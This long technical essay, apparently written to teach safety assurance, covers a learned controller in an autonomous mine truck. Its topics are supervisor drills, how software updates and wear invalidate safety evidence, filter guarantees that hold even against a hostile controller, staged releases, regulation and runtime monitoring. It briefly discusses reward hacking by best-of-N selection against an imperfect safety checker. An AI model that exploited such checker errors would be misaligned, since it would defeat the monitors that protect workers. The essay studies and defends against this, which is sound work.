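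A simple safe state for the mine truck could be to slow automatically from 12 to 3 m/s as soon as its position no longer matches its route. The brakes would then have to take hold within about 78 seconds of the truck passing the junction, compared with about 19 seconds at full speed, so a supervisor who has to finish a 30-second task first could still stop it in time. Stopping automatically would be safer for the crew, but the truck might stop just beyond a blind bend. Both options require correct position data, and a positioning fault could disable both the automatic response and the supervisor's alarm.

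### Checking the control room with CRIOP

Before measuring anyone's response, the mine should look for reasons the task might be impossible. It can do this with CRIOP, a method for checking control rooms that dates from 1990. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) updates the method for automation, AI and remote operation. Users have applied the new version to a remotely operated gas platform, an autonomous ferry in Stockholm and the concept for a fleet of autonomous freight vehicles. The workshops usually take two to five days.

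CRIOP has two main parts. In the first, a group goes through checklists on topics such as alarms, screen layout, procedures and training, which cover how people are supposed to work. In the second, experienced operators, designers and managers talk through a possible accident to find out how people would actually work. They draw a diagram with a row for each person or system and time running from left to right. At every point where an operator has to act, they ask what the operator would perceive, how the operator would interpret it and expect events to unfold, and whether there is enough time to act. They also look for plausible wrong actions.

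The mine could use the dust storm scenario, in which nine trucks have stopped and a tenth takes the wrong road. The group might discover that the wrong-road alarm appears at the bottom of a list, below nine alarms about blocked sensors. A supervisor who saw it might mistake it for a tenth blocked sensor, because both kinds of alarm are red. The map might show the truck but not the work crew, so nothing would suggest that this alarm is more urgent than the others. The supervisor might also press the button for truck 14 instead of truck 41. The mine can fix all of these problems by changing the screens, which is usually better than warning people to be careful.

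Another of CRIOP's example scenarios is a lost connection, after which the ferry continues to its dock and waits there. The mine's trucks stop where they are, so the mine's group would need to ask how the supervisor warns other traffic about a stopped truck that has disappeared from the screen.

CRIOP now also has questions about working with AI. Barry Kirwan, a human factors specialist, adapted them mainly from aviation and describes them as preliminary. One asks whether at least one display shows the state of the system without any filtering by the AI. For the truck, that could be the separate camera picture that lets the supervisor see a pickup the learned controller has missed.

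CRIOP depends on the group's imagination and honesty. If the operators say they would notice the alarm within two seconds, the method includes no timed test to check this. It can find weaknesses in a control room, but it does not produce a failure probability, so the mine also has to test its supervisors.

### Evidence of competence

The evidence should start with a task analysis. Bunn and colleagues recommend safety critical task analysis, in which people who do the job help break it into steps. For each step, they list the likely errors and the conditions that make them more likely, then check whether existing measures are good enough. Bunn and colleagues found that companies often ran this analysis as a separate programme, sometimes through consultants, and did not use it to write performance standards. For the truck, the analysis would produce the steps in the time budget, and those are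 the steps to test.

A simulator can then present faults without warning, such as the wrong-road alarm, a frozen map, or a truck that moves normally while reporting the wrong position. CRIOP's AI questions cover whether operators have practised recognising strange behaviour as well as complete failures, so trainees need to see a learned controller give wrong outputs with high confidence. If every two-hour session contains exactly one fault, trainees will expect it, so some sessions should contain none. Some sessions should also take place at the end of a night shift, when Johnsen and Park say accidents are more likely.

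The pass criterion should apply to each response, not the average. If a supervisor takes 6 seconds in eight drills and 16 seconds in two, the average of 8 seconds is well within the limit, but the supervisor has missed the limit in one drill out of five. Stopping the wrong truck should also count as a failure, however quickly it happens.

Showing that a person is reliable takes as many tests as showing the same for a brake. To rule out a failure probability of 10 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, the mine needs 29 successful drills without a failure. At one drill every three months, a single supervisor would need more than seven years to complete them. A team of 12 would need about seven months, but the result would apply to the team as a whole, and each member would have had only two or three drills. A supervisor who fails half the time has a one-in-four chance of passing two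 drills. Simulator sessions can provide enough drills, while unannounced drills in the real control room show whether the simulator results are too optimistic.

Skills also fade, and operators get little practice when the automation works well. CRIOP specifies retraining at regular intervals but no universal interval. The mine could find its own by retesting supervisors one, three and six months after training. If most can still respond within 10 seconds at three months but not at six, the mine has a reason to retrain them every three months. Kirwan suggests occasionally switching the AI off, or holding simulator exercises without it, so that operators keep the skills they need when it fails.

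A new controller is a reason to retrain supervisors before the next scheduled date. Suppose the old version slowed down well before every junction, and supervisors learned to treat a fast approach as a sign of trouble. If the new version normally brakes later, they will stop the vehicle needlessly or learn to ignore a useful warning. Johnsen and colleagues want companies to consider training even for small software updates. Similarly, a speaker quoted in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* says drillers now need to understand what the automation is doing in the background as well as how to drill.

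### Who checks the developers and the verifiers?

A supervisor can pass every drill and still be unprepared, because drills cover only the faults their designers chose. Lootz and colleagues had so far found no requirements for competence in risk assessment in the development teams they followed, and no plans to familiarise team members with offshore work. Some developers and managers did not know that they had to qualify new technology before using it. A programmer who has never visited a mine might not realise that crews sometimes close a road by parking a pickup across it, and so might never test how an autonomous truck responds.

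The mine could have developers spend some shifts in the control room and then join supervisors and safety engineers in the hazard analysis. The record of that analysis would show whether the developers had identified dangers specific to the mine. Requiring them to take a course instead would repeat the mistake made with the supervisor's certificate.

Few people can judge both a neural network's test data and a tired supervisor's response times, so the mine will probably need a team of verifiers. It could test the team much as it tests supervisors, by giving it a copy of an old safety case with ten planted faults, such as a drill that tested only the day shift. If the team finds only three, its approval is weak evidence that a safety case is sound, whatever the team's qualifications.

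### The case for keeping people

The mine still has a good reason to keep the supervisor because, as PSA points out, people handle unforeseen situations better than equipment does. A supervisor who sees smoke from a truck's tyre might stop the truck, even though no designer had planned for a tyre fire.

The pilots of Flight 1549 showed what people can do in an emergency, but their circumstances helped a lot. They were already flying the aircraft when the birds hit, so they did not have to rebuild their understanding of the situation after hours of watching a screen. They also had long experience and a well-designed cockpit, and Johnsen and colleagues note that the aircraft's designers had allowed for a landing on water. The Tempe operator, by contrast, had almost no warning and had a phone within reach.

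Designers often leave unforeseen events to people because the response is hard to automate, rather than because people handle them well. Drilling Contractor (2024) describes the "leftover principle", under which engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, including tasks too rare or irregular to automate. Many of these tasks are also poorly suited to human control. The driller gets little practice at them, and they tend to arise when the automation is already in difficulty.

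To handle surprises, the supervisor needs an independent view of the road, a safe state that lasts for minutes, real authority to stop production, and enough involvement in normal work to stay alert. Even then, the mine can't measure how well the supervisor will deal with a danger nobody has imagined. Once the drills support it, the mine can count the supervisor in its safety case as a barrier against wrong-road incidents, but it should treat the supervisor's general watchfulness as a safeguard and claim no risk reduction for it.

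## Which evidence stops holding when the system changes?

The mine's evidence consists of past results: a brake valve opened in 0.2 seconds, a truck stopped 299 times in a row, and a supervisor passed the drills. These results support a claim about next month only if the valve, the truck and the supervisor have changed little and face similar demands. In its guidance on barriers, PSA warns that when an operation no longer matches the assumptions behind a barrier, every later step that relies on those assumptions is no longer justified.

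Those assumptions are fairly safe for a bank of rock beside a ramp, but much weaker for a truck that gets new software every few weeks and drives through a pit that changes shape.

### Five changes

The table shows what each kind of change would do to the mine's evidence.

| Change | Evidence that stops holding | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained or self-updating weights | Tests and proofs about the old weights; the count of demands | Tests of the brakes and the separate distance sensor |
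| Other software updates | The matching hash; trials with the old program; timing measurements | Inspections of mechanical parts |
| Worn equipment | Braking trials; the filter's stopping distance; the failure rate used in the PFD | The software hash |
| Changed environment | Sensor trials; the detector's overall miss rate; radio surveys | The software hash; inspections of mechanical parts |
| People adapting | Drill results; response times; the count of demands | Equipment tests |

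#### Retrained weights

Retraining a controller to fix one weakness can make it worse at other tasks. *F4R* (2026) describes a robot that learns from its own failures. After one round of retraining, its success rate at putting fruit in a basket rose from 65 to 100 per cent, but its success rate at putting a cup on a coaster fell from 60 to 50. A second round, which included the new failures, raised the cup task to 90 per cent. All these scores are multiples of 5, which suggests about 20 attempts each, so the drop may have been chance. But *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) also reports that the longer researchers trained a robot policy on one new task, the worse it did on 20 tasks from its original training. If the mine retrains its controller after a near miss on a wet ramp, it therefore has to repeat the tests at junctions too.

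Collecting enough evidence is much harder when a network updates itself. The mine needs about nine working days on the track to collect 299 stops. If the truck's person detector adjusted its weights every night, those stops would test nine different detectors, about 33 times each.

Some proofs can survive retraining. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) proposes certifying a region of weights in advance and then moving any proposed update back inside it. For example, the toy braking network's formula was 2.2 + 0.08n₁ − 0.08n₂, and the mine required braking of at least 2 m/s² for any obstacle within 20 m. If retraining keeps the 2.2 between 2.1 and 2.3 and each 0.08 between 0.07 and 0.09, braking for those obstacles never falls below 2.1 m/s², so the proof still holds. For the person detector, though, the mine has no complete requirement to certify.

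#### Other software updates

An update can undermine safety evidence without changing any learned component. If a new camera driver delivers each image a tenth of a second later, a truck moving at 12 m/s travels another 1.2 m before it reacts, so timing tests done with the old camera driver no longer apply.

An update may even change how well hardware withstands its surroundings. On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the A320's flight controls depend on. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that operators of some 6,000 aircraft had to act within days. The trade press described the remedy as reverting from software version L104 to the earlier L103+. If that is right, the newer software had probably made the same computer more vulnerable to radiation. A contributor to *Technical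 information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, noted that the regulator's order only required operators to "replace" or "modify" the computer. The order therefore does not establish that the update was the cause.

#### Worn equipment

Suppose wear reduces the truck's braking from 3 to 2.5 m/s². At 12 m/s, the truck now needs 34.8 m to stop instead of 30 m. A filter that still assumes 3 m/s² will brake too late, and the truck will hit the pickup at 4.9 m/s, or about 18 km/h. The software hash still matches, but the proof no longer applies to this truck because it assumes braking at 3 m/s².

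In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation to steer a vehicle between ten round obstacles, with a filter that kept the vehicle far enough away to brake. They then changed the vehicle's braking force, acceleration and mass. When the filter still used the original values, the vehicle hit obstacles, mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. Correcting the values stopped the collisions at every setting they tried. The corrected filter intervened more often when the brakes were weak, because the vehicle needed more room. Retraining the controller as well made little difference in many cases.

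In the simulation, the filter received the exact new braking force. A mine operator would have to measure it, and brakes wear a little every day.

Wear also raises the failure rate, and with it the probability of failure on demand (PFD). With tests every six months, the PFD of the truck's sensor, computer and valve was 0.0057. If age doubles their failure rate, the PFD becomes 0.0114, which exceeds the limit of 0.01 even if every part passes its next test. The mine's operators could test every three months instead, but only if they notice that the rate has changed.

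#### A changed environment

A new ramp that is four percentage points steeper takes about 0.4 m/s² off the truck's braking, even with no wear. Other changes affect what the controller sees. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested fourteen robot policies on the same tasks with and without a change partway through. Depending on the policy, the change caused failures in 20.8 to 56.1 per cent of the cases where the policy succeeded without it. The policy that lost the largest share of its successes had the smallest drop in overall score, 11 percentage points, because it succeeded in only about a quarter of cases without the change. A mine that compared only overall scores could mistake a poor controller for a stable one.

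A proof about a neural controller can stop holding for the same reason. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes four test systems in which new obstacles appeared one after another. After each change, the researchers had to repair the controller's safety certificate and verify it again. Retraining everything often took too long, but local repairs restored a valid certificate each time.

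In July 2026, for example, Waymo recalled software that could drive its cars at speed into freeway construction zones. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

#### People adapting

If pickup drivers at the mine learn that the trucks always stop, some may start pulling out in front of them to save time, although the safety case assumed that drivers would give way. The braking function would then have to act more often and at shorter distances than it did in the trials, even though nobody has changed the trucks.

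Staffing changes can have similar effects. If the mine moves fault reporting from the control room to a contractor, supervisors may stop hearing about small problems that used to alert them to larger ones. PSA wants companies to investigate changes in working practices, staffing and the division of responsibilities as they would a technical modification. That is sensible, but informal habits, such as pulling out in front of trucks, are harder to track because nobody submits a change request for them.

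### When the barrier is unchanged but the safety case is wrong

Suppose the program in the truck's braking function fails on 0.001 of demands, and the learned controller creates two demands a year. The expected number of failures is

2 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year.

After an update, the controller creates twenty demands a year. The braking program is identical, so its hash matches and its old test results are as good as ever. But the expected number of failures is now

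20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year.

If the safety case promised fewer than 0.005, that promise is now false, although every document about the braking function is still correct.

The calculated tenfold increase applies to failures that have a fresh chance of occurring on every demand, such as a programming error or a sensor that cannot see through dust. Hidden mechanical faults, such as a seized valve, cannot cause collisions more often than they arise, so the increase does not apply to them. A valve with an average PFD of 0.001 and yearly tests develops about 0.002 such faults a year, so it can cause only about 0.002 collisions a year, even with twenty demands. The usual PFD formula no longer applies at that demand rate, and HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* rules it out for more than two demands per test interval. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) notes that using PFD for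 more than one demand a year can make companies over-engineer the equipment.

A new controller may also create demands of a kind that nobody tested. Suppose the old controller made its mistakes on straight roads, where the distance sensor points directly at the pickup. The new one cuts corners, and in one of its twenty demands a year the pickup is at the edge of the sensor's view, where the sensor misses it half the time. The expected number of failures becomes

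19 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.52 a year.

That is 26 times the figure for twenty ordinary demands, and nearly all of it comes from a single demand. Counting the brake's interventions would show the rise from two to twenty, but not that one of the twenty was much more dangerous than the others.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* points out that a controller unaware of its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. A controller trained behind a filter could come to rely on it, because the filter kept its worst commands from having their natural consequences. A new version might drive faster and waste less fuel than the old one, yet need the barrier to intervene far more often.

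### A guarantee that holds for any controller

The mine could avoid this problem if its guarantee did not depend on how often, or in what way, the controller makes mistakes. Wan and colleagues proved in September 2026 that a filter can provide such a guarantee under three conditions:

1. **The whole permitted set is sound.** Before looking at the controller's proposal, the filter works out which commands it will permit. Every command in that set must leave the machine safe and able to recover.
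2. **There is no other route.** The controller can reach the engine and brakes only through the filter. If it proposes a command outside the set, the fallback takes over.
3. **The fallback is certified.** Engineers have shown that it keeps the machine safe whenever it takes over from a state the filter has protected.

Let αₜ be an upper limit on the chance that the permitted set at step t contains any unsafe command, and η an upper limit on the chance that the design-time safety argument fails. That argument includes the certificate for the fallback. Then

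chance of an accident in T steps ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

If every permitted set is sound and the design-time argument holds, then any command that reaches the brakes comes from a sound set, or the fallback takes over in time, so there is no accident. An accident therefore requires at least one permitted set to be unsound or the design-time argument to fail, and its probability is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of these failures. The sum has no term for the controller, so the limit would stay the same even if a mine replaced the controller with a hostile one halfway through a shift.

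When the truck is travelling at 12 m/s with a pickup 40 m ahead, its control barrier function permits only braking of 1.56 m/s² or more. The filter permits the same commands whether an old controller outputs gentle braking or a new one outputs full throttle. A bad controller will make the truck brake more often, use the fallback more and haul less ore.

#### Why a test of one command is not enough

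The first condition covers the whole set of proposals because a controller can make many. A filter that tests proposals one at a time and wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsafe ones has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten unsafe proposals, if its errors are independent. The 5 per cent rate applies to an unsafe command chosen before the test, but the truck receives a command selected because it passed, which may be an unsafe one that the filter missed.

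The chance depends heavily on the independence assumption. It stays at 5 per cent if the filter makes the same mistake about all ten proposals but rises to 50 per cent if its mistakes never coincide, so a mine that doesn't know how the errors are related has to plan for 50 per cent.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, looked for this effect in simulated robot tasks. A learned policy generated several possible movements, and a checker predicted what each would do. The researchers deliberately added errors to the checker, for example by shifting its predicted object positions by about 10 cm. They discarded every movement the checker flagged as unsafe and took the best of the rest. With 5 possible movements, the checker passed an unsafe one in 95 decisions. With 75 at the same moments, it did so in 161.

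That increase is much smaller than in the ten-tries calculation, which assumes that every suggestion is unsafe. More suggestions also gave the robot more good options. Across all 60 tasks, using a rule that weighed safety against progress, 10.3 per cent of attempts had a safety violation with one suggestion and 9.1 per cent with 75. With a perfect checker, the rate fell to 4.5 per cent. The imperfect checker therefore lost most of the benefit of having more options, though it did not make the robot less safe on average.

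Test scores can also be misleading when a company uses them to choose between versions of a controller. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) reports that choosing the best of 27 noisy test scores made the winner look 9.8 percentage points better than it was. Repeatedly checking the results and stopping at a favourable moment raised the rate of wrongly adopted updates to 16.1 per cent, about three times the intended level. A mine that tries 27 versions and keeps only the winner's test report has weaker evidence than the report suggests.

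#### Risk adds up over time

A small chance of error at each check can add up over a shift. The truck's filter checks ten commands a second, or 36,000 an hour. If each permitted set has up to a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unsafe command, the upper bound on the chance of at least one such error is 3.6 per cent after an hour. After 28 hours the bound passes 100 per cent and is useless. To keep it below 0.1 per cent for a ten-hour shift, the mine would need an error chance of about one in 360 million per check.

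The real risk may be much lower, because errors often come in runs. If a filter's estimate of the grip is wrong for an hour, that is one error, but the sum includes it 36,000 times. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a single limit, Γ, on the chance that the true state falls outside the filter's estimated range at any point during the shift. If the filter calculates the permitted commands by a fixed method that is safe for every state in that range, the calculation adds no risk, and the total limit is Γ + η.

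The stated ranges must hold for all the measurements at once. If distance, speed and grip each have a 95 per cent chance of falling within their ranges, and their errors are independent, there is only an 86 per cent chance that all three will.

A limit that is low for one shift can add up to a high one over a year. Suppose Γ + η is 0.001 and a truck works 700 shifts a year. The limits add up to 0.7 accidents a year, while the mine's original estimate for the braking function was 0.00044. The theorem still holds when the controller changes, but its limit is far too loose to replace that estimate. Matching the estimate would require a limit of about 0.0000006 per shift.

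#### What the filter cannot see

The guarantee also depends on which conditions the sensors can distinguish, such as wet and dry roads. If both produce identical readings, taking more readings does not help tell them apart.

If the readings differ slightly between the two situations, taking more of them can help, but only slowly, and the truck keeps moving towards the pickup in the meantime. Wan and colleagues show that in a common model of noisy sensors, their limit on how well the filter can tell two situations apart grows with the square root of the number of readings. If that limit is 0.1 for one reading, it is 0.5 for 25. With 25 readings, the inequality ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1 therefore means that a filter that lets the wet truck continue only 1 per cent of the time must still stop the dry truck at least 49 per cent of the time.

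The mine can avoid the dilemma by removing one of the two situations, for example by halting haulage after rain until someone has checked the ramps. But sensors can also become less able to distinguish the situations. If mud gradually covers a grip sensor, the filter may no longer be able to distinguish wet ramps from dry ones, even though its software hasn't changed.

#### What still needs checking after a change

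Of the five changes, the theorem covers retraining the controller and software updates that affect only the controller. It doesn't cover retraining a detector inside the filter, because that detector helps determine which commands are permitted. Worn brakes and steeper ramps can also make the set of permitted commands wrong, which is how the simulated vehicle crashed in the experiment by Stolz and colleagues. The theorem assumes that this set is sound and doesn't explain how to calculate it.

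A new controller can also break the conditions indirectly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a safeguard tested with one controller and one command scale is valid only for that combination. Suppose the old controller sent 0.5 to mean an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², and the new one sends 0.5 to mean half throttle. If someone adapts the engine's software but not the filter, the filter will approve the command as an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², but the engine will apply half throttle.

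The theorem also covers only one filter on one route to the machine, whereas the mine's truck has a filter, an independent braking function and a supervisor with a stop button. Wan and colleagues say several gates on separate channels would need a new analysis. For these reasons, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, recommends that developers test an updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback. Such a test would probably have caught the mismatched throttle scale, even though the theorem does not require retesting a sound filter.

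### Waymo and the school buses

A 2025 Waymo recall shows how an update can expose a fault in an unchanged part of the system. Waymo's driverless cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August that year, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

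The feature already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after the August release, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. The fault came from the combination of the feature and the new predictions, so an engineer who tested only the predictions might have missed it and found them better on average. The report mentions no regulator's approval of the release, so the check that missed the fault was presumably Waymo's own.

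Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its monitoring found an event on 22 September that Waymo later identified as the first of this kind. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and traced the cause. Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 citations. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

There were no collisions, and Waymo stated that the cars' sensors for detecting and avoiding people had remained fully functional throughout. Like the mine's braking function, the part that avoids pedestrians was unchanged, but the cars were now driving past stopped school buses, where a child might step into the road. The absence of collisions is reassuring, but a few dozen such events, if there were that many, could not establish a low failure rate.

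The school district in Austin, Texas, said that Waymo cars passed school buses five more times in November, after an earlier software update, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo was still installing its fix until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it yet.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)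 gives this account as preliminary, and the board had not yet determined the probable cause. Waymo's tests of its November software could have been sound and still not have prevented this, because the car acted on a person's wrong answer.

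## How can a barrier be kept verified while the system changes?

Waymo's cars had the school-bus fault for about two months after the wide release, until the company installed a fix on all of them. A mine won't catch every such fault before release either, so it needs a routine for changes that finds most faults early and limits the harm from the rest.

Suppose the mine wants to install version 5 of the truck's learned controller, which it retrained after a near miss on a wet ramp. The braking function, the safety filter and the supervisor's stop button do not change.

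### From proposal to release

An engineer starts by marking every claim in the safety case that depends on how the controller behaves. For version 5, those are the claims about the number and kind of demands on the braking function, and perhaps the supervisors' drill results. The braking trials and hardware tests still count as evidence.

Connections between components are easy to overlook, as with the throttle command whose scale had changed. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a written specification for each boundary between a learned component and the rest of the system, covering units, timing, uncertainty and the conditions in which the component should be reliable. They also recommend numbering versions of these specifications and revising them along with the model, its training data and its operating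 domain. Someone comparing two versions could then spot a change of units before any truck moved.

Next, the mine repeats the tests behind the marked claims. These tests should cover every situation in which an earlier version failed, not just wet ramps. The mine should also test version 5 together with the filter, the braking function and the fallback, and write down the pass criteria before anyone sees a result.

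Version 5 can then run in shadow mode on all 30 trucks, where it receives live sensor data and the computer records what it would have done while the old controller keeps driving. If each truck works 7,000 hours a year, four weeks of this gives about 16,000 hours. A version that missed one obstacle per truck per month would produce about 28 misses in that time. If version 5 misses none, the mine can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate above 1.3 misses per truck per year. That limit is still 13 times the old controller's rate of 0.1, so four weeks without a miss can't show that version 5 is as good as the old one.

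Shadow mode also can't show how version 5 would act after its own mistakes. If version 5 chooses to cut a corner, the truck doesn't follow, so nobody finds out what version 5 would have done next from the wrong side of the road.

Version 5 has to drive for the mine to learn this. The mine might begin with two trucks for two weeks, in daylight and away from other traffic. If each truck missed an average of one obstacle a month, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of seeing no misses in that time, so this small release mainly limits the damage a bad version can do. Ten trucks driving for four weeks would produce about nine misses at the same rate, which is much better evidence. If it doesn't rain during either stage, the mine will still know little about how version 5 handles wet ramps, which were the reason for the new version. It should then let a few trucks drive in the rain before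 all 30 do.

A staged release needs a rule for moving to the next stage. Without one, a system can spread before it is qualified, as happened with Novos, an automated drilling control system used by the oil company Equinor. In June 2022, when Novos was in use on five installations, the regulator Havtil ordered Equinor to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using it. Havtil (2022) also required compensating measures until Equinor had finished qualifying the system. At a meeting in September 2025, Equinor confirmed that Novos was in use on more installations, although it still rated the technology as "ready for first use" and the qualification hadn't changed since the audit. Havtil called this a serious breach. On 19 December 2025, it ordered Equinor to show that Novos could meet the requirements before using it on any further installations, with a deadline of 1 June 2026. The order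 doesn't describe Novos as AI, but a learned controller could spread through a fleet in the same way.

Finally, the mine needs a way to return to the old version. Each truck keeps a copy, a technician has practised reinstalling it, and one named person can order the return without a meeting. Going back is also a change, so supervisors who have got used to version 5 need to know which version each truck is running, and the old version must still work with any maps or sensors the mine has updated since it was replaced.

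### Approving changes in advance

If the mine sent every new version to an outside reviewer, the review would delay safety fixes as much as any other change. American medical-device law offers an alternative. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer then doesn't need a new approval for changes that are consistent with the plan.

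In its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, first finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the specific changes it intends to make. The manufacturer also has to explain how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and install each change, and it has to assess the risks. The device must stay within its intended use. A company whose software looks for heart defects in scans might, for example, get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the retrained software finds at least as many defects as before. The company couldn't use that plan to start selling the software for a different disease.

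Road vehicles are regulated differently in countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, including those in the EU. An authority certifies the manufacturer's software update process for up to three years at a time. For each update, the manufacturer must determine and record whether it affects a type-approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may require an extension of the approval or a new one. The vehicle must also be able to restore the old software or reach a safe state if an update fails. This requirement covers an interrupted installation, but not an update that installs correctly and makes the vehicle drive badly. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no approval for new software, so the regulator relies on recalls such as Waymo's.

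For a mine, the medical model seems more useful, as long as somebody independent approves the plan. The EU's Machinery Regulation leaves some room for such a plan, because it treats a modification as "substantial" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A plan for the truck might allow new controller weights after a fixed set of tests, provided the inputs, command scale and top speed stay the same. A new person detector inside the braking function would need fresh approval, because it changes the barrier itself. A ramp steeper than any in the tests would also need fresh approval.

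Such a plan is harder to write in heavy industry for two reasons. A company can test a new version of scan-reading software by running the old and new versions on the same stored scans and comparing the answers. Recordings are a poorer test of a truck's controller, because the controller affects what the truck's cameras see next. Conditions also differ from pit to pit and month to month. In its 2025 letter to oil companies, Havtil interprets the existing rules as requiring test criteria that represent the area of use and cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation. A plan based on last year's conditions in a pit should therefore expire when current conditions no longer resemble them.

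A bounded plan can also allow safety to decline gradually. If each version is allowed to cause 10 per cent more demands than the one before, ten changes can multiply the demands by 2.6. The plan also needs a fixed ceiling, so that engineers compare each version with the original safety case.

### What to watch in service

The mine's earlier tests rest on assumptions about demands, brakes and sensors, and monitoring can show when one of these no longer holds. Havtil's letter takes the same approach to AI, saying that companies should have a maintenance programme that monitors the system's performance so they can find and correct failures and biases throughout its life.

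A number on a screen is of little use unless someone has decided what to do about it. The thresholds below are invented.

| Indicator | Threshold | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on the braking function | Three in the fleet within a 28-day period | Stop further release; compare versions; return to the old one if version 5 caused them |
| Near misses | Any truck stops less than 10 m from an obstacle | Park that truck; read its log and test its brakes |
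| Fallback use | Twice the usual number per 100 hours, for a week | Return to the old version and review every case |
| Sensor disagreement | Scanner and distance sensor differ by more than 1 m for over a second | Slow to 3 m/s; park the truck if cleaning doesn't help |
| Breached assumptions | Measured braking on a dry road falls below 3 m/s² | Park the truck until someone repairs the brakes or changes the filter's setting |

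The threshold is three demands in 28 days. At the old rate of 0.1 per truck per year, 30 trucks produce 0.23 demands in that period on average. If demands occur at random, the chance of three or more in one period is about 0.17 per cent, so false alarms will be rare. But if the rate rises tenfold, the chance of reaching the threshold in any one period is still only 40 per cent, and the mine would typically need two or three periods to notice. A threshold of two would catch the rise sooner, but with about a one-in-four chance of a false alarm every year.

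The braking function's log, however, can't include a pickup that the function failed to detect. To count those, the mine needs another source, such as position trackers on the pickups, which a program can use to work out how close each truck came. An unusually low number of interventions can also be a warning. A filter that normally corrects 50 commands a week and suddenly corrects none may have been disconnected.

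Someone should also look at what the fallback did each time, because a simple count of cautious manoeuvres would include the harmful ones. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its perception system had misclassified the situation, and the planner started to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

Companies don't always keep up with the monitoring they already have. Offshore reported that Havtil found inadequate monitoring of the alarm systems at the onshore control room for Equinor's Valemon field, along with deficiencies in the monitoring of process safety functions. Havtil also found that the criteria for updating the field's risk analysis were not adequately met. Adding a learned controller to a control room in that state would give the staff more to monitor when the existing monitoring is already inadequate.

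### Testing a learned barrier function while it works

The mine can count demands on the brakes, but tipping over is too rare and too serious to measure that way. The barrier against tipping over might use a learned function B, and the barrier's guarantee holds only if B does not rise on average from one moment to the next. Cao and colleagues developed a way to test this condition while the machine is running.

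One rise in B proves nothing, because bumps and gusts push it up and down all the time. The method therefore works like a gambler who keeps betting that B will rise. The gambler starts with M = 1, and at each step

new M = old M × (1 + λ × (new B − old B))

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler has to choose λ before seeing the new value of B, and λ may not exceed 1 divided by the old B. That limit keeps M from becoming negative even if B drops to zero. If B really does not rise on average, the bets make no profit on average, so the average of M never exceeds 1. It follows that

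chance that M ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when M reaches 20. If more than 5 per cent of gamblers reached 20 and stopped there, their winnings alone would push the average above 1.

With an ordinary statistical test, checking the growing data often enough will probably produce a false alarm. The inequality limits the chance of any false alarm across all the checks in a run to 5 per cent, so the mine can check every tenth of a second.

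In this invented example, the gambler always makes the largest permitted bet.

| Check | B | λ | Multiplier | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.020 | | | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 50.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 33.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 41.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 16.7 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 0.420 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 21.0 |

The alarm sounds at the sixth check, while B is still well below 1, the lowest value it can have in an unsafe state.

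With the largest bets, M always equals B divided by B's starting value, so losses while B falls offset gains when it later climbs. Suppose B starts at 0.20, falls to 0.02 on a straight road and then climbs to 0.40 in a bend. M ends at only 2, whereas a gambler who placed no bets during the fall and then bet the maximum would have reached 20. Cao and colleagues therefore adjust the bet to the recent trend and place no bet while B has mostly been falling. This rule misses the beginning of each climb because betting starts only after B has already risen for a while.

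#### How well it worked

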